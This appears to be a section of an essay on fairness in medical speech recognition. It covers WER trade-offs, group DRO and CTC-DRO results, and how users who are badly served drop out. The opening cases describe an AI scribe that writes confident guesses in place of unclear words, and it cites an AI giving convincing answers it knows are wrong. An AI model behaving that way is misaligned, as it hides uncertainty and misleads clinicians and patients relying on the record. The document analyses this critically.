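Suppose two AI scribes can't reliably recognise ten of a patient's words. The first marks each as unclear, while the second writes its best guess, which is right 30% of the time. Measured by WER, the first makes ten errors and the second makes seven on average, so a buyer who compares error rates will choose the second. But nothing in its transcript shows readers which of the guessed words are wrong.

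Both scribes recognise speech equally well, so a capability failure can't explain the difference between them. By the Codex test, the guesser is misaligned if its users would prefer a marked gap and the model can distinguish its weak guesses from its strong ones. Amazon's study of voice clusters suggests that confidence scores contain some of this information. Shah and colleagues describe a related example of misalignment, in which an AI gives convincing answers it knows are incorrect.

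More capable models won't necessarily stop guessing. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, a larger language model lowered the word error rate but invented more words. The Codex researchers meant "alignment" to cover problems that stay the same or get worse as models become more capable. The word fits the model itself better in this case than in the other two.

Suppose a developer has recordings like Google's, confirms that training on them cuts errors by a third without raising them for other speakers, and still releases the old model. The model's motives, if it has any, are the same as before, so its alignment by Christiano's definition hasn't changed. The failure is clearly unfair, and it is no longer a capability failure for the company, which could release a better model and has decided not to.

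The four-premise argument fits this case only in part, because the developer has detected the problem. The right complaint against the developer is that it knowingly accepted a harm. The argument still applies to a buyer who sees only the average and does not know that a better version exists.

Suppose an AI scribe and a trained human listener both get 30% of a patient's words wrong from the same recording. It would be odd to call the scribe misaligned just because of its error rate, since it may be doing as well as anyone could with that audio. The patient still gets a worse record than other people. Whether that disparity is unfair depends partly on what else the service offers, such as more time, a communication aid or someone who knows the patient's speech.

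Equal error rates can also hide differences in behaviour. A trained listener may leave a gap where a word was unclear. If the scribe puts a drug name there instead, it has the same problem as the guesser in the first case, even though its WER is no higher than the listener's.

### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also change the training target. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, study a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

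minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

During training, the method keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so examples from that group have more influence on the next adjustment.

Models A and B below have the error rates from the earlier example of an update, where a small group speaks 2% of the words. Adding an invented model C shows how the choice of target affects which one wins:

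| Model | WER, everyone else | WER, small group | Average WER | Highest group WER | Average of squared WERs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 80% | **5.52%** | 80% | 144 |
| B | 5% | 51% | 5.92% | 51% | **77** |
| C | 12% | 48% | 12.72% | **48%** | 187 |

Most people would probably pick B, even though A has the best average and C does best on the worst-group target. A is nearly useless to the small group. C triples everyone else's errors compared with A and is only three points better than B for the small group.

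This is an old dispute in political philosophy. Hashimoto and colleagues connect worst-group training to John Rawls's argument for making the worst-off group as well off as possible. They also cite critics who found this too averse to risk, and John Harsanyi's alternative of adding up everyone's welfare with diminishing returns. Squaring the error rates before averaging is a simple version of Harsanyi's idea, because each extra error counts for more when someone already has many. This method also selects B, so a developer who rejects Rawls's view doesn't have to use the plain average.

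Worst-group training did well on image and text tasks. In one test, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird's habitat. Standard training had an accuracy of 97.0% on average but only 63.7% in the worst group. Group DRO, a worst-group training method, had an accuracy of 93.5% on average and 91.4% in the worst group.

The method worked only when Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training early or penalised large weights in the network. Without these measures, a large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the method has nothing to correct, even though the network still performs poorly on new examples from the small group. The method also requires a group label for every training example, which for disabled speakers raises the privacy problems described earlier.

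*CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) applied group DRO to speech recognition in sets of six languages. Compared with standard training, group DRO raised the error rate of the worst language in seven of 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14. One cause was that the usual loss for CTC models tends to grow with recording length. Spanish had many long recordings, so it received a large weight even though it was among the best-recognised languages. Some languages also had losses that further training couldn't reduce, and they drew weight away from the rest.

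The modified method compares similar amounts of audio from each language and stops any one weight from growing too large. It lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14 settings, by up to 47%, and gave the best average in 13. Disabled speakers may not see the same gains, but the length problem probably applies to them too, since people with aphasia produce long recordings with few words.

Errors in the reference transcripts can also undermine worst-group training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that if one group has much noisier labels, this training either fits the noise or fails to equalise the losses. This is a realistic worry, because Amazon's transcribers disagreed more often about the voices its system recognised least accurately. Giving disordered speech more weight in training can also increase errors. In Google's experiment, the heaviest weighting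 raised WER for people with mild impairments to 15.1%, compared with 10.7% when the model was trained without disordered speech.

### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues point to a way in which average-based training can make a gap grow. People who get bad results stop using a product, so they supply less data for the next version, which may then serve the remaining members of their group even worse. For each group, the model is

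users next round = users now × ν(R) + new users

where *R* is the group's average loss and ν(R) is the share of users who stay, which falls as *R* rises.

Suppose 1,000 people start using a dictation product each month, of whom 20 have a speech disability. They have a WER of 50% and everyone else has 5%. If the share who leave each month equals the error rate, the numbers eventually settle where departures match arrivals:

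speech disability: 20 / 0.50 = 40 users

everyone else: 980 / 0.05 = 19,600 users

The group makes up 2% of new users but 0.2% of all users, so it has a tenth of the weight in training on user data that it had at the start. If the next version's word error rate for the group rises to 80%, only 25 of these users remain.

The researchers' simulations show that this can happen even to two groups that start with equal numbers and similar accuracy, because small random differences build up. They also collected 1,000 responses from people who typed tweets in African American or standard American English with an autocomplete tool. To avoid needing group labels, they trained one version to minimise

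average of max(0, ℓ − η)²

which ignores examples with a loss below a threshold η and gives extra weight to those far above it. With η = 1, losses of 0.5, 2 and 3 count as 0, 1 and 4. Under this method, the share of people typing African American English who would keep using the tool rose from 70% to 85%, with only a slight fall for the others. These figures combine survey answers with a simulation, since nobody followed real users over time.

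The method has a serious weakness for medical speech. A recording with a wrong reference transcript also has a high loss, so the software can treat bad data as speech from a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their approach unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as loans and criminal justice.

Patients don't usually choose their doctor's scribe, so they can't stop using it as dictation users can. Staff can stop using it for them, as some social workers do when they avoid transcription tools with certain families. These departures affect later versions only if the supplier trains on its customers' recordings, but they change the average error rate either way. In the dictation example, average WER across users is 5.9% at the start and 5.1% once the numbers have settled. The product appears to have improved, but the model hasn't changed and most of the people it failed have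 left.
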